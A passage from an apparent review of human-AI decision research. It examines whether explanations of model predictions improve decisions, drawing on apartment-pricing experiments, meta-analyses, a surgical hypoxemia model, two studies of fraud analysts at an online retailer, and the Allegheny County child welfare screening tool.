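The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that estimated prices without a model. As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights. Following it would have helped, because the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates. The researchers designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 in how closely people followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller difference.

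A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the country, gave nearly the same results. This is a clear case of an explanation doing better on the proxy task without detectably improving decisions. It is better evidence than the tie in the food experiments, because the proxy task showed a difference between explanations and the samples were much larger.

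The proxy task did better at identifying the worst display. In both experiments, people who saw all eight features with their weights made the largest errors both in simulating the model and in estimating prices. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, so it needs confirmation. It fits Baer and colleagues' view that failing a simulation test is more informative than passing one. A developer would have been right to discard the eight-feature display based on the test, but would have gained no measurable benefit from using it to choose the best display.

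### When a good simulation makes a decision worse

The last two apartments in the first two experiments were there to catch the model out. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment of that size, according to the researchers. Nobody knows the true price, since the apartment doesn't exist, but participants without a model gave lower estimates than those who had one.

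People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though seeing the weights might have helped them notice the problem. They also made worse price estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Both findings held in the second experiment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons. One is that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment. The other is that the proxy task itself influenced participants' price estimates, because the number they had written down as their guess at the model's prediction was still visible when they estimated the price. Participants who could simulate the model well had written down a figure that was too high. Those who couldn't had often assumed that the model would allow for the odd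 layout and had written down a lower figure, which may have protected them from the model's mistake.

When the same person does both tasks, predicting the model's output first may change their later decision, so that it no longer shows what they would have decided without the prediction task. Using separate groups, as in the food experiments, avoids this problem, but the groups may differ in other ways.

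The third experiment, with about 1,000 people, had participants estimate all the prices before they heard of any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. There was again no significant difference between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature model whose weights were hidden. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. Looking closely at each apartment first may have helped them notice the extra bathrooms, much as making a preliminary judgment helped people in Green and Chen's experiment.

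In a pilot for this experiment, people instead estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's predictions. They had apparently learned how much the model added to the price for a bathroom and begun to do the same. So simulation skill does carry over to decisions, but it makes people's estimates more like the model's, including where the model is wrong.

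The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the simulation step. It used only the two-feature model and added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. As before, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated predictions, so the harm doesn't depend on having simulated the model first. Half of the participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates overall, and among people who saw it, the weights no longer made a significant difference, though some of the difference may have remained for the smaller apartment (p = 0.10).

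These results suggest that an explanation can distract people from the case. In the food experiments, by contrast, people may have paid too little attention to the explanation. In both studies, the clearest differences in accuracy appeared when the AI was wrong. An evaluation that averages over mostly ordinary cases can miss these differences, even if participants make real decisions.

The participants had no special knowledge of property and received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50, regardless of how well they did. A real buyer, with money at stake, might look harder at a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers also tested only one linear model in one neighborhood, and they warn that results may differ for other models and users.

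### Trust and preference as measures

Ratings are easy to collect, so researchers often use them in place of either kind of test, but they can be misleading. In the food experiment, the decision-makers trusted and preferred the version with ingredient lists, and 68% found it more helpful, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. A developer who followed their preferences would have chosen the version that made them more likely to accept bad advice.

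The trust question is hard to interpret even apart from this. Participants rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Both versions of the AI were right equally often, so their accuracy gave no reason to trust one more than the other. Adding explanations of either kind raised the average rating from 3.17 to 3.56. That is an improvement only if people trusted the AI too little before, which the ratings don't show.

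In the first apartment experiment, people followed the two-feature formula and the eight-feature model without weights equally closely, but they reported more confidence in the formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The ratings therefore did not track behavior in that experiment either, although the discrepancy was small. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

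Other work also suggests that ratings are a poor way to find out whether a tool will lead to good decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. They also cite Green and Chen's finding that people who were more confident in their own performance tended to perform worse. Ratings may still help predict whether people will agree to use a tool, which matters because even an accurate tool can't improve decisions if nobody uses it.

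### The average effect across many experiments

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) support their framework with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. They say it covered 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations, and that providing explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is a single measured difference, so an experiment that tests three displays and measures both speed and accuracy can contribute six. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. About 85% of the effect sizes come from decisions, and most of the rest come from tasks such as writing.

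Vaccaro and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The food experiment follows this pattern. People did far worse than the AI when working alone and about as well as the AI when they had its help.

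The analysis includes explanations only as a possible reason why results differ between experiments. The researchers compared effect sizes from conditions with explanations to those from conditions without them and found no significant difference. This comparison does not isolate the effect of adding an explanation, because the two sets of conditions often come from different experiments with different tasks and participants.

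Suppose that every explanation adds 5 points to accuracy, but researchers tend to include explanations in harder tasks, where the AI's recommendation alone helps by 5 points less. The total benefit of the AI would then be the same with and without explanations, so the comparison would show no effect even though every explanation helped. The comparison could just as easily overstate the effect. A better estimate would average the differences from only those experiments that compare a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus an explanation, as the food experiment did.

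Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That priority is reasonable, given how much research has gone into explanations and how little benefit the pooled results show, but those results don't prove that explanations do nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to check.

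The factor that mattered most was whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. Combining the two beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. People alone classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own opinion.

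If that is right, explanations may help little when readers know too little to spot an error, as in the many studies that deliberately choose unfamiliar tasks. People may also need time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamines the experiments in the meta-analysis for features such as feedback and practice trials, and argues that explanations could help people learn when to rely on the AI. A short session without feedback would miss this benefit.

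A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), gives a more favorable result. It used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This again compares different experiments, and the researchers call it exploratory. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some associations may be due to chance.

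Differences in technology may also help explain why this result differs from the earlier one. The new analysis leaves out simple predictive models and simulated AI systems, so it would exclude both the food and the apartment experiments. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts that the reader didn't know, whereas a list of weights mostly describes the model. The favorable result therefore provides little evidence about the kind of score that a county shows its caseworkers.

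The two analyses also differ on who benefits. The earlier one found no significant difference between types of participant. In the newer one, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). Nearly everyone in the food and apartment experiments was a crowdworker, and people who do a job every day may use the recommendation and the explanation differently.

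## Trials with professionals on their own work

Crowdworkers who estimate apartment prices for a flat fee have little experience of property to draw on. Professionals know their field, but a trial with professionals can still fail to show whether an explanation helps them. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, list four requirements for testing real-world usefulness:

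1. A real task, scored by what the organization is trying to achieve.
2. Real data from the place where people will use the model.
3. Real users, who do the task for a living.
4. A design that isolates the incremental effect of the explanation, with the right comparisons, enough cases and a sound statistical analysis.

They credit the list to *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which three of them wrote with Hemank Lamba. They argue that existing evaluations each fail to meet at least one of the requirements. Zytek and colleagues' study of child welfare screening, for example, had real screeners but used scores based on synthetic data. The fourth requirement is easy to overlook because a trial can have expert participants and an impressive result without meeting it.

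### A score and an explanation tested together

During surgery, anesthesiologists try to prevent hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, which can harm the heart and brain. The usual monitor shows a drop only after it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) presents Prescience, a model built from the records of about 53,000 procedures at two hospitals. Prescience estimates a patient's risk of hypoxemia and shows which factors raise or lower that risk. In one example, the odds of hypoxemia were 2.4 times the normal level, mainly because the patient was heavy and taking shallow breaths.

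The researchers replayed recorded surgeries to five practicing anesthesiologists, who estimated each patient's risk of hypoxemia. Each anesthesiologist had Prescience's risk estimate and explanation for about half of the cases and only the usual patient data for the rest. The researchers scored the anesthesiologists' estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with hypoxemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

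| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at any time in the surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Risk in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors did better with Prescience, but none of them saw its risk estimate without the explanation. Someone who ignored the explanation and copied the estimate would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, which is better than the doctors did with both the estimate and the explanation. The estimate could therefore account for the whole improvement, and the explanation may even have made the doctors do worse. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

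The explanation also had little chance to help participants in the way its designers intended. Lundberg and colleagues argue that a doctor who knows the cause of a rising risk, such as a drop in the volume of each breath, can plan a response. But the participants only had to estimate the risk, and the model's estimate was already on screen. Asking them what they would change, such as the ventilator settings or a drug, would have tested the explanation better.

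SHAP, which grew out of the same line of research, has since become the dominant explanation method in the field, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026). The review, which covers research up to March 2026, also reports that prediction models remain largely unused at the bedside and that the field has no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

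### Three fraud analysts

Two studies at a large online retailer included the comparison that the anesthesiology study lacked. The retailer's model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000 for risk of fraud. The system approves purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review the ones in between and a few others, using details such as the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the card's history. They therefore mostly see purchases for which the model's prediction is least certain.

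Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three of these analysts review past purchases whose outcome was already known. The analysts first saw only the data for 200 purchases, then the data and the score for another 200. In the last stage, they also saw explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 purchases for each method. TreeInterpreter is a feature attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. Half the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline each one.

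The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score added, and 56.5% to 59.7% with both the score and explanations added. They took an average of 59.5 seconds per purchase with the data alone, 44.6 with the score, and 43.0 to 50.3 with the score and explanations.

In their abstract, Jesus and colleagues say that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone. The gains ranged from 5.5 to 8.7 points, and none was statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described this result as a statistically significant increase, which makes the conclusions of the two fraud studies look further apart than they are.

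The results are too uncertain to rule out a real gain from explanations. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gain from SHAP at about 9 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The 51.0% accuracy with the score alone comes from only 200 reviews. If chance made that figure too low, it would make the score look harmful and the explanations look helpful. The 11-point fall in accuracy when the analysts saw the score (p = 0.08) was significant only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

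The three explanation methods often listed different features for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5% of their listed features, while SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53%. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features and listed the same one in about 90% of its explanations. An analyst with LIME's list would have started by checking quite different features from an analyst with TreeInterpreter's, yet accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods.

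### Changes in the later study

Amarasinghe and colleagues returned to the same retailer and three analysts, and gave them purchases they had not seen before. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, which matches the rate among those that analysts normally review. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. They reviewed 500 purchases with each version of the screen.

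The researchers added two placebo explanations that looked like the real ones. One listed features randomly chosen from those available to the model. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or whether the amount contained a 4. Like the random highlighting in Lai and Tan's experiment, the placebos help show whether any benefit comes from the content of an explanation or just from having one on the screen.

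The other main change was in how the researchers scored the decisions. Accuracy gives a wrongly declined $10 book the same weight as a stolen $2,000 laptop, so they replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. The calculation starts from what each outcome is worth to the retailer, as a multiple of the purchase's value:

- Approving a legitimate purchase brings in the sale, worth 1, and the customer's future business, worth λ. The total is 1 + λ.
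- Declining a fraudulent purchase neither earns nor loses anything.
- Declining a legitimate purchase is a false alarm. The customer may pay with another card, so the retailer loses the sale only with probability β. It loses the customer's future business with probability δ. The expected loss is β + δλ.
- Approving a fraudulent purchase is a missed fraud. The retailer loses the item and pays a surcharge, and may later face more fraud and penalties from card companies. The loss is α.

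Percent dollar regret, or PDR, is then

PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of false alarms + α × value of missed frauds] / [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate purchases]

The denominator is what the retailer would earn if every decision were right. The researchers set λ = 3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, so a false alarm loses 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the purchase. They give α as −3, which makes sense as negative revenue, but it has to be +3 in this formula because with −3, missing a fraud would reduce the regret.

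Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent, and they raise 10 false alarms and miss 8 frauds.

- Loss from false alarms: 10 × 0.8 × $100 = $800
- Loss from missed frauds: 8 × 3 × $100 = $2,400
- Possible revenue: 85 × 4 × $100 = $34,000

PDR = $3,200 / $34,000 ≈ 9.4%

These analysts made 18 mistakes, so their accuracy was 82%. With the same accuracy, regret would be only 4.2% if all 18 mistakes were false alarms, but 13.9% if 3 were false alarms and the other 15 were missed frauds, which is every fraud in the set. Approving all 100 purchases without reading them would be 85% accurate, with a regret of 13.2%.

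With these weights, declining has the lower expected loss once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%. An analyst who wants to protect revenue should therefore decline some purchases that are probably legitimate, just as the screeners in the earlier example should investigate some families whose child is probably safe.

Some of the parameters are little more than informed guesses, which the preprint of the study, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), explains in an appendix. Customers returned an average of 2.3 times within a year, which the researchers extended to a long-term value of three purchases. The analysts advised them on the cost of a missed fraud and the chance of losing a customer. The researchers had no data on how often a false alarm loses the sale, so they chose 50%. They then tried many other combinations, with α from 1 to 6 and λ from 0 to 5, and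 found no significant difference in regret between any versions of the screen, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact weights.

Escalation makes regret hard to interpret on its own. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst is always right and added 600 seconds to the decision time for each escalated purchase, so an analyst who escalated everything would have zero regret but take more than ten minutes per purchase. Since they didn't put a price on time, readers have to look at regret and decision time together.

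### Results with and without explanations

In the table, "reading time" is the average time after subtracting the 600-second penalties, calculated from the published escalation rates.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
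| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

The score saved the analysts about 28 seconds per purchase (p = 0.0001) and raised their accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03). It barely changed the regret, because almost all the extra correct decisions came from fewer false alarms, which cost much less than missed frauds.

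Most of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations. The escalation rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, which accounts for about 22 seconds at 600 seconds per escalation. The analysts' own reading time fell by only about 6 seconds. The score therefore saved time mainly by helping analysts settle more cases themselves, and this saving is valuable if an escalation really takes 600 seconds.

Adding an explanation to the score made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or escalation. SHAP explanations slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter explanations by 14 seconds (p = 0.03). LIME added about 6 seconds, which was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave analysts one more thing to consider without telling them anything useful they didn't already know.

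The placebos fit that account. Reading time was at least as long with random or irrelevant features as with real explanations, so the slowdown seems to come from having any list to read. But the placebos may have done some harm. Analysts caught 30% of the frauds when shown irrelevant features, compared with 49% when they saw only the data and the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues call the results similar, but even with only about 75 frauds per version, a gap this large would seldom arise by chance in a single comparison. However, the study included many comparisons, and the analysts saw the placebos last.

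### More confidence, same decisions

After each purchase, the analysts rated their confidence in the decision. They chose the highest rating for 12% of purchases with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Regret was also highest with LIME, although the difference was not significant. The analysts rated the information on the screen more highly when it included a real explanation.

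Experienced staff therefore showed the same mismatch between ratings and performance as participants in the laboratory experiments. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports a more worrying case from a study of matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made significantly worse decisions. That study used a proxy task with stand-ins for the real users, so it is weaker evidence about professionals than the fraud study.

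The fraud analysts could evidently tell a sensible list of features from a silly one. With the placebos, their confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone. They also rated the information on the screen lower than when they had seen only the data, even though the screen still showed the same data and score. A developer could use such ratings to discard a broken explanation, but they wouldn't show whether a plausible one leads to better decisions.

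### Why the two fraud studies differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as "drastically different" from the earlier one and attribute this to their more realistic design. The results for adding explanations to the score are closer than that suggests, since neither study found a significant gain in accuracy. The results differ more clearly for the score alone, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the study by Jesus and colleagues and raised it by almost 6 in the later one.

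We can estimate the effects of the base rate and the scoring by applying the error rates from Jesus and colleagues to a set of purchases in which 15% are fraudulent. The calculation below assumes that the analysts would have made each kind of error at the same rate as in the study, and that all purchases have the same value.

| | Reported accuracy, half fraudulent | Accuracy if 15% are fraudulent | Regret if 15% are fraudulent |
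|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

In the reported figures, analysts were most accurate with the data alone. At the realistic base rate, accuracy is higher with each of the three explanation methods than with the data alone, because most purchases are legitimate and analysts raised fewer false alarms when they had explanations. Measured by regret, the data alone, LIME and SHAP are practically tied. This supports Amarasinghe and colleagues' argument that an artificial base rate or the wrong measure can lead a study to the wrong conclusion.

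But the score alone comes last in every column, so neither the base rate used in the calculation nor the measure can explain why it did well in the later study. The analysts made different decisions in the two studies. With the score on screen, they caught 25% of the frauds with a 20% false alarm rate in the study by Jesus and colleagues, and 49% with a 12% false alarm rate in the later one.

There are several possible reasons. Half the purchases in the earlier study's sample were fraudulent, which may have thrown off analysts used to seeing few frauds, and they approved about 77% of the purchases. In the later study, analysts could escalate the hardest cases and had more practice with the experimental setup. The 51.0% may also have been a fluke. Because the researchers changed all of these conditions at once, the two studies can't show which change mattered.

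### What the lack of an effect can rule out

The later study had too few frauds to detect a moderate change in regret. If all purchases had the same value, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions of the screen would be about 3 percentage points. The values vary, so the margin is wider. An explanation that cut regret from 9% to 6%, saving a third of the lost revenue, could easily have gone undetected, and so could one that raised it to 12%.

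Amarasinghe and colleagues report statistical power only for decision time because they found no significant difference in regret, although power matters most when a result is not significant. They are right that they found no evidence of a benefit, but the data on regret are not enough to support their stronger claim that explanations did not help the analysts. The slowdown in decisions is reasonably well supported.

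The analysts all saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Because the order was fixed, any change over time could look like an effect of the screen. The share of purchases that analysts declined fell from 22% with the data alone to 17% with the score and between 12% and 16% with the explanations. The displays may have made them more lenient, or they may have gradually noticed how few frauds there were. The researchers suggest that analysts may have taken longer with SHAP than with the random features because they had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

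The analysts probably got faster with practice as the trial went on. If so, practice accounted for part of the time saved with the score, and the explanations slowed the analysts down by more than the measured difference. Showing each analyst the versions in a different order, or mixing the versions from one purchase to the next, would have separated the effect of practice from the effects of the score and the explanations. The researchers ran the stages in order, as Jesus and colleagues had done to let analysts get used to each new kind of information.

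With three analysts, it is also hard to say how other people would respond. The researchers assigned purchases to the versions at random, and the results held after they adjusted for differences between the analysts. The adjustment makes the averages for these three people more reliable, but it doesn't show whether a fourth would behave like them. The three were all the analysts available for this work, so the results are directly relevant to the retailer. To rely on them, another company would need to assume its staff use explanations in similar ways.

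Even these three analysts described using the explanations differently in interviews afterwards. One said explanations could point to parts of the data worth examining. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, which was quicker. The third read each explanation carefully and checked it against the data, and expected to get faster after learning to trust the explanations. The analysts may have done some of this checking only because they knew they were in an experiment, in which case explanations would take less time in normal use.

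The analysts also described parts of the job that the trial had left out. They had fewer purchases to review than usual, and one found the work much less stressful. They normally receive regular feedback, including examples of their mistakes, which might teach them when an explanation is worth following. Their managers also often set goals for them, which change with the client and the season. Before a holiday such as Black Friday, speed may matter more than in an ordinary week. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked out the costs of each error after the trial, so the analysts didn't know exactly how the researchers would score their decisions.

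## Observation of decisions in public agencies

The retailer's fraud analysts knew that researchers would score their decisions, and they had fewer cases to review than usual. Staff in a public agency have a supervisor, a queue of cases, and a real family or job seeker waiting for the result. Several research teams have studied what such staff do with a model's output. In most of these studies the staff saw a score without an explanation, so the results are poor evidence about whether explanations help, but much better evidence about the conditions in which an explanation would have to work.

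### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk model at its child welfare hotline since 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the output as the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. In the first version, a second model predicted whether someone would report the child again. Workers saw a single number from 1 to 20, the highest score either model gave any child in the report. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", which workers could screen out only with a supervisor's approval.

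Some of the scores were wrong because the software had been reading zeros where the county's databases held other values, so the model missed parts of some families' histories. An experimenter could not ethically have planted such errors in real cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used them to find out whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. They recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 referrals, leaving out cases in which workers had no choice, such as allegations that the county must investigate by law.

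| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, with the tool | 71% |
| Marked mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

The county screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many families as its staff can handle. Its choice of families did change. Workers took some notice of the score, but when it was too low they often screened the case in anyway. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

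A forward simulation test asks people to predict the model's output. A worker who read the full history and expected a score of 17 would be marked wrong if the model gave 13, even though the job required noticing that gap.

These comparisons measure workers' decisions against the model's own corrected score, not against the child's safety. A worker could match that score by reading the records that the software had dropped, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to these records was a key factor. Investigation results are a more independent check. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families that workers screened out.

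When the correct removal score was 18 or more, workers screened in about the same share of cases whatever score the screen displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. If the display made no difference in these cases, it is unclear why the share rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool and know of no other policy change at the time, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule one out. The errors also weren't random. A false zero can only replace an existing record, so the errors affected families with some history, which workers could look up for themselves.

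De-Arteaga and colleagues consider two ways an explanation might have affected the workers. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, since a worker would have seen "no past referrals" beside a family with several. Or workers might have trusted the list, stopped opening the original records, and so missed more of the errors. The data can't show which would have happened because every worker saw the score without an explanation.

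Real decisions also affect groups of people in ways that an accuracy score on a simulation task does not capture. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw only small changes by race after the tool was introduced, with slightly fewer Black children and slightly more White children screened in. Rittenhouse (2026) later found that the same tool reduced disparities between Black and White children in both screening and removal from home.

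### Workers who bet on the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the same office for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, when staff had been using the tool for about five years. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched only 21 decisions that involved the tool, 14 of them made by two supervisors, so most of their findings are based on what workers told them.

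Workers still saw only a number or a message that the case was mandatory. The county publishes documentation of the model online, but it told its own staff little about how the model works because it feared they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted.

So the staff taught themselves, partly by forward simulation. Call screeners described reading a file and betting with each other on what the score would be. They also did their own form of counterfactual simulation by running the tool without one family member, then adding the person and running it again.

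Kawakami and colleagues say workers' guesses about the score were often accurate, though they didn't measure their accuracy. Workers correctly believed that repeated referrals and younger children raise the score. They also believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, which is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then added two new ones to a case and saw the score go up. A supervisor recalled a score that fell from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

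Knowing what drives the score was useful when workers also knew something about the family. If a family had been reported many times and screeners had gathered from the calls that the parents were reporting each other in a dispute, they could work out why the score was high and discount it. But workers who could guess a score did not necessarily know what to do with it. They said they generally disregarded scores in the middle of the range because they couldn't tell what a 12, for example, should mean for the decision.

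### What workers learn from the phone call

In nearly all their examples of overriding the tool, the workers relied on a fact that the model didn't have. In one case the father's record had apparently pushed the score up, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but workers screened the case in because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative. The researchers also watched a screener set aside a parent's criminal record because it was more than ten years old and the parent had since started a new life.

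Since 2018, the model has received information about the current allegation, but only as a category such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict". A screener who has spent 20 minutes on the phone with a teacher has nowhere to enter the other details from the call. A decision-theoretic benchmark has to allow for this private information.

Kawakami and colleagues say their observations support De-Arteaga and colleagues' guess about how workers had caught the faulty scores, but the support is only partial. To correct a false zero, workers needed only the proper record, which was in the county's system. Most of the examples in the later study concern information that no database held. Workers probably used both kinds of information, but neither study traced a corrected score to the fact that led to the correction.

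Evidence from another public service suggests that workers do have the knowledge they claim. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared the use of a risk score, job seekers' own choice and counselors' choice to decide who receives counseling in Flanders, Belgium. The counselors appeared to have valuable private information about the job seekers. The employment service used the score to assign only a small fraction of the job seekers to counseling.

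### Supervisors and workload

Allegheny's analytics team holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the mandatory screen-ins. Workers didn't know whether there was an acceptable rate, but several believed they had exceeded it in some months. Some said they go along with a high score against their own judgment. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

These are perceptions, and the study can't show how many decisions they affected. But the researchers did observe one similar case. A screener who had said that the score had never changed their recommendation saw a high score and switched from screening out to screening in. The screener said "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level. An interview alone would have missed the tool's influence on this person, and in a laboratory measure of reliance the switch would probably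 have counted as trust.

Workload pushes workers both toward screening cases in and toward screening them out. Overriding a mandatory screen-in requires a written justification, which workers found tedious and thought nobody used, so agreeing with the score saves time. One worker said they usually follow the recommendation more when in a hurry. But every screen-in gives a caseworker another family to investigate. The caseworkers don't see the score, and they had complained to one supervisor about being sent out on cases that seemed minor. The researchers watched this supervisor screen out a case with a score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers.

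*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child welfare agency, also argues that researchers need to study decisions inside the organization, with its pressures, time limits and scarce resources. Participants who predict a score in an experiment don't risk annoying a caseworker, and nobody checks their override rate.

The pressures may also change people's behavior over time. Allegheny's workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had because they had got used to it and stopped expecting their feedback to make a difference. The records that De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed end in December 2017, so the independence they found may have weakened since. A one-hour study session would miss such a change.

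### Removal in two years or danger today

Most workers in Allegheny were judging whether a child was in danger now, while the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers reported only for skipping school. Their scores can be high because their families have long records with public services, but missing school doesn't put a 15-year-old in immediate danger.

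Kawakami and colleagues found that workers focused on the immediate allegation for reasons beyond distrust of the score, which a deputy director had given as part of the reason. Some workers rejected the idea of screening on a long-term forecast at all. Others were willing to consider it but didn't know how much weight to give a two-year risk against a mild allegation. Explaining why the model gave a score of 16 would not settle that, since the right weight depends on what the county wants from screening.

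One screener pointed out that only the agency can remove children, so its involvement makes removal more likely. The outcome the model predicts therefore depends partly on the decision the prediction is supposed to inform.

Despite the mismatch, all four supervisors and some of the screeners said the score helped when they were unsure. One screener found it useful for checking their own reaction to a dirty house, since that reaction might reflect cultural differences more than danger to a child.

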